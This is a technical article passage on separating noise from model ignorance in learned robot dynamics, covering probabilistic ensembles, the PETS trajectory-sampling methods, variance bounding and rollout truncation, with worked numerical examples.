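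The "wet-chicken" problem is closer to robotics. A canoeist paddles on a river 5 units wide and 5 long that ends in a waterfall. The reward rises as the canoe gets closer to the waterfall, but going over it sends the canoe back to the start. The current is strongest along one bank and the turbulence along the other. If the canoe is in midstream, 1 unit from the waterfall, and the canoeist doesn't paddle, the equations give a 37.5% chance of going over. Otherwise the canoe ends up between 2.5 and 5 units from the start.

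Depeweg and colleagues trained their network on 7,500 transitions from random paddling. The data were scarcest in one corner at the upstream end, but epistemic uncertainty was highest in a corner beside the waterfall. They explain that the dynamics are harder to learn there because the next state may be either nearby or back at the start. In an earlier version of the work, *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) suggest that a distribution of outcomes with two peaks takes more data to learn than one with a single peak. Counting visits to each state would therefore not have identified the corner with the highest epistemic uncertainty, and total uncertainty did not single it out either.

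They then tested whether the split leads to better data. In each of 150 rounds, the method chose 5 new points from 50 random candidates, and they retrained the network from scratch. One version chose the points with the highest epistemic uncertainty and another chose those with the highest total uncertainty. A Gaussian process that assumes bell-curve noise was another baseline. The scores are average log-likelihoods on test data, where higher is better, and the ± ranges come from five repetitions.

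| Task | Chosen by epistemic uncertainty | Chosen by total uncertainty | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-dependent noise | −1.79 ± 0.03 | −1.92 ± 0.03 | −2.09 ± 0.02 |
| Two-peaked noise | −2.04 ± 0.01 | −2.06 ± 0.02 | −2.86 ± 0.01 |
| Wet-chicken | 1.18 ± 0.16 | 0.57 ± 0.20 | −3.22 ± 0.03 |

On wet-chicken, the gain of 0.61 means the network assigned a typical test outcome about 1.8 times the probability density. There was no clear gain on the task with two-peaked noise. Depeweg and colleagues explain that total and epistemic uncertainty behaved similarly there, so both versions would have collected data in much the same places. These are small problems, each repeated only five times, and the quality of the split depended on how the network was fitted.

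Later work supports using mutual information to choose data, but for a different reason from the usual one. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) compared mutual information with the drop in predictive entropy that unlimited data would eventually bring. When the model had few data, mutual information could be a poor estimate of that drop, even in very simple problems with exact inference. It more closely tracked the next observation's effect on the parameters, which is the effect that matters to an engineer choosing the next few experiments.

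### What each source means for action

When the spread in a drone's predicted trajectories comes from gusts of wind, collecting more data won't remove it. The engineer can instead leave a wider margin, have the drone measure and correct its course more often, or choose a more sheltered route. If the spread comes from ignorance of the dynamics, the engineer can collect more data, or keep the drone out of unfamiliar states until that data has been collected.

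Suppose a robot's predicted clearance from a wall follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 m and a variance of 0.25 m², so the risk of hitting the wall is 16%. The engineer replaces the wall with foam and makes one test pass, and the robot clears the foam by exactly 0.5 m. If 0.24 m² of the variance was noise and 0.01 m² was ignorance, the total variance falls only to 0.2496 m² and the risk is still 16%. If 0.01 m² was noise and 0.24 m² was ignorance, the total falls to about 0.02 m² and the risk on the next pass is about 0.02%. The test could also have given a clearance of 0.1 m, in which case the engineer would have learned to avoid the route.

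When the robot has to act at once, it has no time for a test, and both noise and ignorance count towards the risk of a crash. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent forced to decide. The two settings predicted average clearances of 0.7 m and 0.3 m, each with noise of 0.3 m. The risk is 1.0% under the first and 15.9% under the second, so with both equally plausible it is 8.4%. An engineer who counted only the noise around the overall average of 0.5 m would get 4.8%. A designer may still want to penalise the two kinds of uncertainty differently, and Depeweg and colleagues proposed a risk measure with a separate weight for each.

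The source of uncertainty matters again when a question involves more than one robot or trip. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other, and that an analyst who mislabels it may miss this. Suppose a warehouse sends two robots towards a loading dock, and each has a 10% chance of failing to stop. If independent noise causes the failures, there is a 1% chance that both fail. That chance rises to 10% if the risk comes entirely from a 10% chance that the floor is too slippery for either robot. The second robot is then useless as a backup, although its own predicted risk is the same in both cases.

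### An unmeasured payload

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (their word for aleatoric) if not. The same spread can therefore change category without any change in the physical system.

Suppose a robot carries a load on half of its trips but has no sensor for it. Braking from a given speed, it stops after 1.0 m on average when empty and 1.6 m when loaded, and other noise adds a standard deviation of 0.1 m. For a model that receives only position and speed, identical inputs lead to very different stopping distances. These distances have a standard deviation of 0.32 m, which even unlimited data of the same kind would not reduce, so by the practical test this is aleatoric uncertainty. If an engineer then adds a load sensor, the effect of the load is epistemic uncertainty until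 the robot has braked a few times with the new readings. After enough runs, the model can predict that effect, and only the 0.1 m remains. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty, also notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even a coin toss becomes more predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state.

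A new sensor isn't always necessary. The loaded robot also accelerates more slowly, so a model that receives the last few states could infer the load from them, just as past values helped to predict the point moving round a circle. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a model that tracks additional hidden variables can turn what a simpler model treats as noise into structured variation.

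The choice of function also affects what looks like noise. Suppose the robot brakes at exactly 1 m/s² with no noise, so that its stopping distance is half the square of its speed. An engineer fits a straight line to runs at speeds spread evenly between 0 and 2 m/s. The best line leaves errors with a standard deviation of 15 cm, however many runs there are, and a model that also outputs a variance will treat those errors as noise. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, from 2025, describes two schools of thought about such cases. One counts the 15 cm as aleatoric because no model in the chosen class can remove it, while the other does not, because a quadratic would fit perfectly.

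Bickford Smith and colleagues think the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cover too many different quantities and would replace them. They start from the decision someone has to make and measure uncertainty by the expected loss of the best available action. How much of that uncertainty is reducible then depends on the loss function, the learning method and the policy for gathering new data. Young similarly concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated way of collecting more data.

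The objection is correct, but it doesn't make the distinction arbitrary for an engineer with a particular robot. Once the sensors, the type of model and the source of data are fixed, the question of how much spread more data would remove has a definite answer. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend the two categories as a practical way to show which uncertainties the modeller could reduce. But the engineer can't conclude from the label "aleatoric" that nothing will help, since a cheap load sensor might improve safety more than another metre of clearance.

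Treating a hidden load as ordinary noise can also distort a rollout. The real load stays on the robot for the whole trip, but a model that draws new noise at every step simulates a robot that is loaded at one step and empty at the next. Over many steps the effects of this noise partly cancel, so the simulated trips vary less than the real ones.

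## How does an ensemble represent both kinds of uncertainty?

Splitting a prediction's variance into noise and uncertainty about the model's parameters requires several plausible settings of those parameters. In a probabilistic ensemble, these come from training several neural networks on the same task. Each network, or member, outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The members' variances estimate the noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of their means estimates the parameter uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) presented this method for neural networks in general. Chua and colleagues then used it for dynamics models in their 2018 system, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling).

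### What each member learns

If the state consists of D numbers, each member outputs D means and D variances. Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which is, up to constants,

L = Σₙ Σ_d [(μ_d − s′_d)²/σ_d² + log σ_d²]

The sums run over the recorded transitions n and the state's numbers d. μ_d and σ_d² are the outputs for the state and action in transition n, and s′_d is the recorded result. This version has a diagonal covariance, so it treats the errors in different numbers as independent. For the half-cheetah's 17 numbers, a diagonal covariance has 17 entries to predict and a full one has 153.

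As with the braking cart, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error. If that error is 0.04 m², predicting a variance of 0.01 quadruples the first term and raises the average loss by 1.61, while predicting 0.16 enlarges the second term and raises the average loss by 0.64. A variance four times too small therefore raises the loss more than one four times too large.

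Each member's predicted variance measures only the errors of that member's mean on the training data. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that this variance absorbs all the remaining error as if it were aleatoric.

### Where the members' differences come from

The members start from different random weights and often train on different data. In a bootstrap, each member's training set consists of N random draws, with replacement, from the N recorded transitions. A given transition is missing from a member's set with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 37% when N is large.

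Chua and colleagues gave each ensemble member different initial weights and a different bootstrap sample of the data. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, trained ensembles for autonomous vehicles and wheeled robots whose members differed only in their initial weights. According to *Deep Ensembles* (2019), random initial weights are sufficient in practice, and the bootstrap can hurt performance. A likely reason is that each bootstrapped member trains on only about 63% of the distinct transitions.

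Training fits all members to the same recorded outcomes, so they tend to agree near the data. The loss has no terms for states far from the data, so a member's prediction there depends on its initial weights and how it happened to fit the nearest transitions.

Straight lines show how quickly the disagreement can grow. Suppose a robot brakes 20 times, at speeds that average 1 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, and noise varies its stopping distance by 0.1 m. An engineer fits many lines, each to a resampled set of these runs. At a speed z standard deviations from the average, the lines' predictions scatter by roughly

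(0.1/√20) × √(1 + z²)

This is about 2 cm at 1 m/s and 11 cm at 2.5 m/s.

Neural networks have no formula this simple, so the evidence comes from experiments. Chua and colleagues fitted an ensemble to 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve with a wide gap in the middle. The members agreed near the points and tended to disagree far from them. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of disagreement with the model's real error across the state space of a simulated pendulum with known dynamics. Both were low near the training data and higher away from it. This is only a tendency, and members can agree on a wrong prediction.

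### Five predictions for one stop

A robot is about to brake. Five members predict that it will stop after 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8 m, each with a variance of 0.04 m². By the law of total variance, the total is the average of the variances plus the variance of the means:

- aleatoric part: (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04)/5 = 0.04 m²
- epistemic part: (0² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²)/5 = 0.02 m²
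- total: 0.06 m², a standard deviation of 0.24 m

If the engineer had trained the same five networks on squared error, the networks would have output only the five means. If those means had been the same as before, the reported variance would have been 0.02 m², all of it epistemic. A single network trained on squared error would have output one distance and no variance.

The difference matters if there is a drop 1.5 m ahead. The table assumes that each single network predicts a mean of 1.0 m.

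| Model | Reported variance | Predicted chance of going over |
|---|---|---|
| One network, squared error | none | 0 |
| Five networks, squared error | 0.02 m² | 0.02% (if treated as a bell curve) |
| One network, likelihood loss | 0.04 m² | 0.6% |
| Five networks, likelihood loss | 0.06 m² | 1.9% |

The last figure is the average over the five members' bell curves, and most of it comes from the member that predicts 1.2 m. An engineer who trained only one network with the likelihood loss could have gotten any of the five, with a predicted risk anywhere from 0.02% to 6.7%.

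Squared error is formally the likelihood loss with every variance fixed at 1. Chua and colleagues warn against using that variance in rollouts, because 1 m² has nothing to do with the robot's actual noise.

### A few good fits instead of a posterior

A Bayesian posterior assigns a probability to every setting of a network's weights, based on how well the setting explains the data and how plausible it was beforehand. A Bayesian prediction averages over all settings, weighted by probability. An ensemble instead averages equally over a few settings, each found in a separate training run.

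*Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) describes the ensemble members as peaks of the posterior, not samples from it, but adds that for linear models they do follow the posterior. According to *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025), two searches may end at the same peak, the peaks may deserve very different weights, and the ensemble leaves out the competing settings around each peak. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) notes that the members' variety depends on randomness in training, such as the initial weights, and that bigger networks are less sensitive to their initial weights.

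*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) argues instead that an accurate predictive distribution does not require samples from the posterior. Separate training runs find very different solutions, and averaging their predictions can approximate the predictive distribution better than averaging many samples from around one solution. *Deep Ensembles* suggests the same explanation for why ensembles tend to beat approximate Bayesian networks in benchmarks.

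That argument is persuasive for average accuracy but weaker for safety. The predicted risk depends directly on how widely the members scatter, and nothing in the training makes them scatter as widely as the posterior does. Even five perfect posterior samples would give only a rough estimate of the posterior's spread. The standard deviation of five draws from a normal distribution falls between 0.35 and 1.67 times the true value in 95% of cases. With 100 draws, the range is 0.86 to 1.14.

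### Measuring disagreement

The variance of the means is the simplest measure of disagreement. For a state described by several numbers, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the equivalent measure, the average squared distance of the members' predictions from the ensemble mean. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies ensembles to games, uses the largest difference between any two members' reward predictions and calls it a conservative indicator. For the five stopping distances, the largest difference is 0.4 m. Adding members can increase the largest difference but never reduce it, so a threshold chosen for five members does not suit fifty.

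Another option is to draw one random sample from each member and compute the variance of the samples. This variance includes both noise and epistemic uncertainty. Kim and colleagues used it when their robots were carrying out a task, because a robot should avoid unpredictable states whatever the cause. For data collection, they wanted only the epistemic uncertainty, so they used a divergence, which compares the members' whole distributions.

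Divergences also measure disagreement about the size of the noise, which the variance of the means misses. The original paper on deep ensembles compared each member with the pooled distribution, but this comparison has no closed formula for Gaussian distributions and is slow to compute at every step of every rollout. Kim and colleagues used the Jensen–Rényi divergence, and *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* used a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence, both in versions that have closed formulas. The two divergences give very different values on small examples.

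| Members' predictions | Variance of means | Jensen–Rényi | Geometric Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five means, noise variance 0.04 m² | 0.02 m² | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| The five means, noise variance 0.0004 m² | 0.02 m² | 1.61 | 15.6 |
| Two equal means, noise of 0.1 m and 0.5 m | 0 | 0.02 | 2.40 |

Both divergences measure disagreement relative to the noise. The members' means are equally far apart in the first two rows, but where the noise is small the predictions hardly overlap, and a single test would show which member is closest. This makes a divergence useful for choosing experiments. The variance, in square metres, is easier to interpret when the goal is to keep a robot away from a drop. The Jensen–Rényi divergence is very small in the third row even though the members disagree fivefold about the noise, so a threshold chosen for one measure can't be reused for another.

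### Variances far from the data

The loss constrains an ensemble member's predicted variance only at the training points. Elsewhere the variance can take any value, and Chua and colleagues saw it occasionally collapse to zero or explode towards infinity. A planner will find such states because it searches through untried actions.

PETS bounds the variance with two lines of code. The network outputs the logarithm of a variance, and the code bends it smoothly towards an upper and then a lower limit. Written in terms of the variance v itself, the two lines amount to

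v₁ = 1/(1/v + 1/v_max), then v₂ = v₁ + v_min

Suppose v_min is 0.01 m² and v_max is 0.09 m². A raw output of 148 m² becomes 0.10 m², and a raw output of almost zero becomes 0.01 m². Training adjusts the two limits along with the weights, and a small penalty keeps them close to the lowest and highest variances on the training data. Chua and colleagues report that this helped significantly. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) still recommends clipping the log-variance to a reasonable range, in its case to keep the variance from exploding early in training.

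The bounds remove absurd values but don't make the remaining ones correct. If all the training data come from dry floors, the upper limit is roughly the largest noise on a dry floor, and the model can't predict that ice is noisier. Only disagreement among the ensemble members can then warn that the predictions on ice may be unreliable.

### One peak and independent errors

Each member outputs a single bell curve, and adding members doesn't remove this limitation. On the oily table, every well-trained member predicts the same bell curve, centred between the cart's two real stopping distances. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is therefore low, even though the predicted distribution has the wrong shape. Pooling the predictions of five members can produce several peaks, but these come from differences between the members, not from separate outcomes in the data.

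The diagonal covariance also causes errors in the predicted spread when errors in different state variables are correlated. Suppose poor grip leaves the cart further along and faster than expected, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m in position and 0.1 m/s in speed. If the two errors are perfectly correlated, the position a second later has a standard deviation of 0.2 m. A model that draws them independently predicts only 0.14 m, because it pairs long distances with low speeds as often as with high ones. If the errors had opposite signs, the model would predict too much spread.

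### Hard cases that the loss neglects

The likelihood loss can also make the predicted mean less accurate. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network with this loss on a plain sine curve with very little noise. After 10 million updates, it still had not fitted the whole curve, whereas a network trained with squared error reached the best fit in 100,000.

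The likelihood loss neglects hard regions because it divides the gradient that corrects the mean by the variance. Up to a constant, this gradient is (μ − s′)/σ². Suppose the network's error is 0.01 in an easy region and 0.5 in a hard one, and its predicted variances equal the squares of those errors. With squared error, the gradients are 0.01 and 0.5, so the hard region gets 50 times as much correction. With the likelihood loss, they are 0.01/0.0001 = 100 and 0.5/0.25 = 2, so the easy region gets 50 times as much. The network keeps refining what it already predicts well and treats the rest as noise. On a simulated task in which an agent slides an object, the neglected transitions were the most important to model correctly because they recorded the physical interactions.

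Seitzer and colleagues address this problem with the β-NLL loss, which multiplies each transition's loss by σ^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant during training. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary likelihood loss. With β = 1, the mean gets the same gradient as under squared error, but the network still learns a variance. They recommend starting with β = 0.5, which gives both regions in the example a gradient of 1. The table shows the prediction errors (root mean square, lower is better) on their two dynamics tasks.

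| Task | Likelihood loss | β-NLL, β = 0.5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding an object | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 |
| Picking and placing with a robot arm | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00103 |

Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see this problem in their experiments, which included predicting the properties of molecules. Several older methods, including the plain likelihood loss, did well there when training continued until the mean stopped improving. The two results may differ simply because the data did. To check for the problem on a particular robot, an engineer can train a squared-error network on the same transitions and compare the two models' prediction errors.

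Jordahn and colleagues did find that the variances shrink towards zero. A large network can fit every training point exactly, including the noise. Its training errors then vanish, and the loss keeps falling as the predicted variance shrinks. The resulting variance matches the training data perfectly but is useless for new data. They solve this by fitting the variance afterwards, on held-out data that was not used to fit the mean. β-NLL does not solve this problem. In *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which studies a statistical application outside robotics, β-NLL closed less than a tenth of the gap in test likelihood between the standard method and cross-fitting, and its predictions remained overconfident.

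### Alternatives and their costs

| Model | Noise | Ignorance | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Yes, but usually the same size everywhere | Yes | Computation grows with the cube of the number of transitions |
| Bayesian network with latent inputs | Yes, including several peaks | Yes | Approximate inference and hundreds of samples per prediction |
| Dropout | Only if the network also outputs a variance | Roughly | Many passes per prediction |
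| Ensemble of deterministic networks | No | Yes | Several networks to train |
| Probabilistic ensemble | Yes, as one bell curve per member | Yes | Several networks to train |

A Gaussian process, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the recorded ones, has a well-behaved variance away from the data and learns from few transitions. But ten times as many transitions require about a thousand times as much computation. Common versions also assume that the dynamics are smooth, which suits a swinging pole better than a foot hitting the ground. Chua and colleagues found that one controller based on Gaussian processes slightly outperformed PETS at balancing a pole but needed too much computation to run on their larger tasks.

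Depeweg and colleagues used a Bayesian network with latent inputs for the wet-chicken problem. Chua and colleagues describe ensembles as simpler because they add no settings to tune.

Dropout needs only one network. It switches off random units, makes a prediction, and repeats this many times to get a spread of predictions. With a fixed dropout rate, this spread does not necessarily shrink as data accumulate. For example, in a model with a single weight w that is dropped with probability p, the prediction for input x has variance p(1 − p)w²x², regardless of how many transitions were used to fit w.

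*Disentangling Uncertainties by Learning Compressed Data Representation* (An, Hou and Du, 2025) trains a network to tell recorded transitions from invented ones, without assuming that outcomes follow a bell curve. To make a prediction, the method starts with many random candidate next states and moves them, by gradient steps with added noise, towards values that the network scores as genuine. The spread of the accepted candidates estimates the noise, while low scores and distance from the data indicate ignorance. The method represented multi-peaked outcomes that the existing methods in the comparison failed to represent. But every prediction requires a search, which would be slow for a planner that makes thousands of predictions per decision.

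### Ensemble size and cheaper substitutes

Chua and colleagues found five members sufficient in all their experiments, and most recent systems use a similar number. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared ensembles of one, three, five and seven on four simulated tasks. A single member did worse, ensembles of three to seven performed about the same, and the paper used three to save computation. But it measured task performance, and a small ensemble can perform well while still estimating the spread poorly. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) uses eight members but gives each a variance that does not depend on the state, so its noise estimate is the same on an oily patch as on a dry one. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains a pool of 100 networks, draws a smaller active ensemble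 from it, and weights the members by adjustable beliefs about which are right instead of weighting them equally.

Cheaper designs repeat only part of the model. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) trains several dynamics heads, small networks that predict the next state in a shared internal representation, and reports that using several significantly reduced the experience needed to learn. *CLAPS* (2025) keeps a single network and treats only its final layer of weights as uncertain, using a bell-curve approximation called the last-layer Laplace method. If Φ holds the final layer's inputs for all the training data, W is a diagonal matrix of inverse noise variances and λ sets the strength of the prior, the covariance of those weights is

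(ΦᵀWΦ + λI)⁻¹

For a layer with 500 inputs, this means inverting one 500 × 500 matrix instead of training four more networks. The method can miss epistemic uncertainty in the earlier layers. Jordahn and colleagues describe how training can compress the deeper layers until they no longer preserve the distances between inputs. The final layer might then receive similar inputs for an icy floor and a dry one, and the reported epistemic uncertainty would stay low.

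None of these substitutes has replaced the probabilistic ensemble for robots whose state is a short list of positions and speeds. Frauenknecht and colleagues call it a particularly successful architecture in their 2026 paper on model uncertainty, and it is the model behind the Mini Wheelbot's racing policy. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses one to train a filter that keeps a robot out of states where it might fail or where the model is too uncertain.

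## How does the spread grow along a sampled trajectory?

A probabilistic ensemble predicts only one step ahead. To predict where a robot might be after 50 steps, the software has to propagate both the noise and the members' disagreement through all 50 steps. The same ensemble can give final variances that differ by a factor of three, depending on how the software does this.

### Twenty particles and five networks

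PETS uses trajectory sampling, which simulates many random trajectories for each plan. Chua and colleagues score a candidate action sequence as follows:

1. Copy the robot's current state 20 times. The copies are the particles.
2. Assign each particle to one of the five ensemble members.
3. Give the particle's state and the plan's next action to that member, which outputs a mean and a variance for the next state.
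4. Draw the particle's next state at random from that bell curve.
5. Repeat until the horizon.
6. Add up the rewards along each particle's trajectory and average the 20 totals.

Each draw comes from a single bell curve, but the particles can still split into groups. If a pole is balancing upright, a tiny random push tips it left in some rollouts and right in others, and gravity amplifies the difference. After a few dozen steps, the particles form two clusters with almost none in between. Single bell curves can produce this split only if it develops over several steps. On the oily table, one step has two distinct outcomes, so the particles are drawn from a distribution with the wrong shape.

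Even with only 20 particles per candidate sequence, the planner needs 1.25 million network predictions per decision, because it scores 2,500 sequences over a horizon of 25 steps. Chua and colleagues consider fewer than 20 decisions per second undesirable for a robot, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each decision.

### A new member at every step, or one for the whole rollout

Chua and colleagues tested two rules for assigning members to particles. In TS1, each particle draws a new member at random at every step. In TS∞, each particle keeps the same member for the whole rollout.

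The argument for TS∞ is that the real dynamics are unknown but don't change from one step to the next. Suppose the engineer knows the size of a robot's wheels only to within 2% (one standard deviation), and the ensemble members disagree by the same amount. The robot drives 1 m forward in one step and 1 m back in the next. Whatever the true wheel size, the two errors cancel, so the robot ends where it started, apart from noise. TS∞ predicts this, but TS1 may use a large wheel on the way out and a small one on the way back, so its particles scatter around the start with a standard deviation of 2.8 cm.

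TS1 predicts too much spread in that example, but too little when the robot keeps moving in the same direction, because a persistent error then adds up instead of cancelling.

### A small unknown drift

Suppose a robot's position changes at each step according to

s_{t+1} = s_t + u + b + w_t

Here u is the movement the planner commands and b is a constant drift, perhaps from a misaligned wheel. The engineer has only enough data to estimate b with a standard deviation of 0.02 m. The last term, w_t, is noise drawn anew at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m.

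After H steps, the drift has moved the robot by H × b, while the noise terms have partly cancelled. The variance of the final position is therefore

H × 0.1² + H² × 0.02²

At 50 steps, the noise contributes 0.5 m² to the variance, and uncertainty about the drift contributes 1.0 m². TS∞ gives the full 1.5 m² if the spread of the members' drifts matches the engineer's uncertainty about b. TS1 draws a new drift at every step, as if b were another source of noise, and gives only H × (0.1² + 0.02²) = 0.52 m².

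| Steps | From noise (m²) | From ignorance (m²) | TS∞ (m²) | TS1 (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.104 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.04 |

If there is a wall 2 m beyond the average position at step 50, the predicted chance of being past it is 5.1% under TS∞ and 0.28% under TS1. Testing one-step predictions could not reveal this difference because the two methods agree exactly at one step. Ignorance accounts for only 4% of the variance after one step, but under TS∞ it accounts for two thirds by step 50.

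Researchers who use Gaussian processes found the same problem in their own methods. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* that established techniques often treat successive evaluations of the learned function as independent, which can underestimate the uncertainty and lead to failures in safety-critical applications. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022) also call the independence assumption in earlier work incorrect in *The Past Does Matter*.

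Redrawing the model can change the average cost as well as the spread. If the cost is the squared distance from the expected end point, its average after 50 steps is 0.52 with TS1 and 1.5 with TS∞. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* trains its policy on rollouts that redraw the model at every step, although its algorithm also works with one model per episode. The paper notes that the policy with the highest average return in the one-model version is called Bayes-optimal.

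These figures assume a fixed list of actions, as the PETS planner does when it scores its candidates. Feedback changes them a great deal. If the robot steers back half of its offset at every step, the drift no longer accumulates but holds the robot at a steady offset of 2b. The total variance levels off at 0.0149 m², of which ignorance contributes 0.0016 m². TS1 gives 0.0139 m², so the choice between the two methods hardly matters here.

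### Separating the two uncertainties

TS∞ has another advantage, which is that it sorts the particles into groups, one for each member. At any step of the rollout, the software can then estimate both kinds of uncertainty:

- The aleatoric variance is the variance of the particles within each group, averaged over the groups.
- The epistemic variance is the variance of the groups' averages.

This again applies the law of total variance, but to a whole trajectory instead of a single prediction. In the drift example, each group has a variance of 0.5 m² at step 50, and the groups' averages have a variance of 1.0 m². The method doesn't work with TS1 because a particle passes through many members and belongs to no group.

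With 20 particles and five members, the estimates are rough because each group has only four particles, so noise still affects its average. Even if all five members were identical, the groups' averages at step 50 would have a variance of about 0.1 m², which the software would report as ignorance. Using more particles solves that problem, but the spread of only five members is still a rough guide to the engineer's uncertainty.

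### Simpler ways to carry a prediction forward

Chua and colleagues also tested three alternatives to trajectory sampling. The simplest and fastest carries forward only the mean, as a single particle.

Moment matching pools all the predictions at each step, fits one bell curve to them, and draws new particles from that curve. This removes any split between groups. If the pole falls left in half of the rollouts and right in the other half, many of the new particles will be near the upright position. Earlier work nevertheless found that moment matching can help a system learn from less data. Chua and colleagues relay one hypothesis, that it smooths the planner's scores and implicitly penalises distributions of outcomes with several peaks, which often occur only when a system is out of control.

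Distribution sampling is a compromise. For each particle separately, it fits a bell curve to all the members' predictions and draws the particle's next state from that curve. Particles on the left therefore stay on the left, but no particle follows one member for long because the method blends the members' predictions at every step.

| Method | What it passes to the next step | Variance in the drift example after 50 steps (m²) |
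|---|---|---|
| Mean only | One average state | 0 |
| Moment matching | Particles from one bell curve for everything | 0.52 |
| Distribution sampling | Particles from one bell curve each | 0.52 |
| TS1 | Particles, each with a new member | 0.52 |
| TS∞ | Particles, each with its old member | 1.5 |

Of the five methods, only TS∞ keeps each particle linked to its own drift, so only TS∞ gives the correct variance.

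### The PETS comparison

In 2018, Chua and colleagues compared these methods on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching and pushing with a seven-jointed robot arm, and running with the half-cheetah. They combined the propagation methods with four types of model, which ranked as follows by final performance:

1. probabilistic ensemble
2. single probabilistic network
3. ensemble of deterministic networks
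4. single deterministic network

The probabilistic ensemble did best on every task except the cart and pole. A single probabilistic network, which represents no epistemic uncertainty, did better than an ensemble of deterministic networks, though both were close behind the probabilistic ensemble. The complete system reached the final performance of PPO, a standard method that learns without a dynamics model, in fewer than 100 trials on all four tasks. On the half-cheetah, it needed 125 times less data than PPO.

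The propagation method mattered much less. Moment matching was competitive on the simpler tasks but unreliable on the half-cheetah.

There were two exceptions. When Chua and colleagues added random errors to the cart's actions, with a standard deviation of 10% of the allowed range, planners generally had to propagate uncertainty to perform consistently. Propagating uncertainty also protected planners when the horizon was too long. They explain that the particles spread out so far in the later steps that the average reward there hardly depends on the action, so the steps the model can't predict have little effect on which actions the planner chooses. A rollout without spread gives a precise but wrong prediction of the distant future, and the planner acts on it.

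The comparison measured reward, not constraint violations, so it doesn't show which method predicts risk best. In the drift example, TS1 and TS∞ predict the same average position, but their predictions of the risk at the wall differ by a factor of 18. A planner whose reward is proportional to distance travelled would choose the same plan with either method, so an experiment that recorded only reward would find no difference. PETS also replans after every step, which limits how far a persistent error can carry the robot.

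### Stopping a rollout where the members disagree

The software can also stop a rollout before its errors become too large. MBPO trains a policy on short rollouts and lengthens them on a fixed schedule during training, which assumes that the model becomes accurate everywhere at about the same rate. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht et al., 2024) instead stops each rollout when it reaches a state where the ensemble members disagree too much.

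The threshold adapts to the model. In each round of training, the software starts many rollouts from recorded states and measures the disagreement after one step. It takes the 95th percentile of these values, averages it over all rounds so far, and multiplies the result by a factor the engineer chooses. In an experiment on a simulated humanoid, the threshold started high and fell during training, as the policy needed more precise data. With a fixed threshold, learning became unstable.

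They also cap every rollout at 10 steps because the threshold limits the error of each step, not the total. Their theory shows why a cap is necessary. Let Δ be the largest difference between the model's and the system's next-state distributions in the region where the rollout may go. (This is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.) If the reward per step is between 0 and 1 and future rewards count in full, the predicted return over T steps can exceed the true one by at most

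2Δ(1 + 2 + … + T)

With Δ = 0.01, the limit is 1.1 for 10 steps, where the maximum return is 10. For 100 steps, the limit is 101, which is more than the maximum return for that length and so guarantees nothing.

On standard simulated robots, the method learned substantially faster than MBPO, especially on the humanoid and the four-legged ant. As expected, a threshold that was too loose led to model exploitation. One that was too strict also destabilised learning, which Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of data left for training the policy.

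### Infoprop

Longer rollouts require a measure of how much error has accumulated. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2025) proposes one in a method called Infoprop, which treats the model as a noisy communication channel. The signal is the real system's next state, including its real randomness, and the noise is the model's error. Infoprop removes the estimated noise from the rollout and keeps a running total of the information lost.

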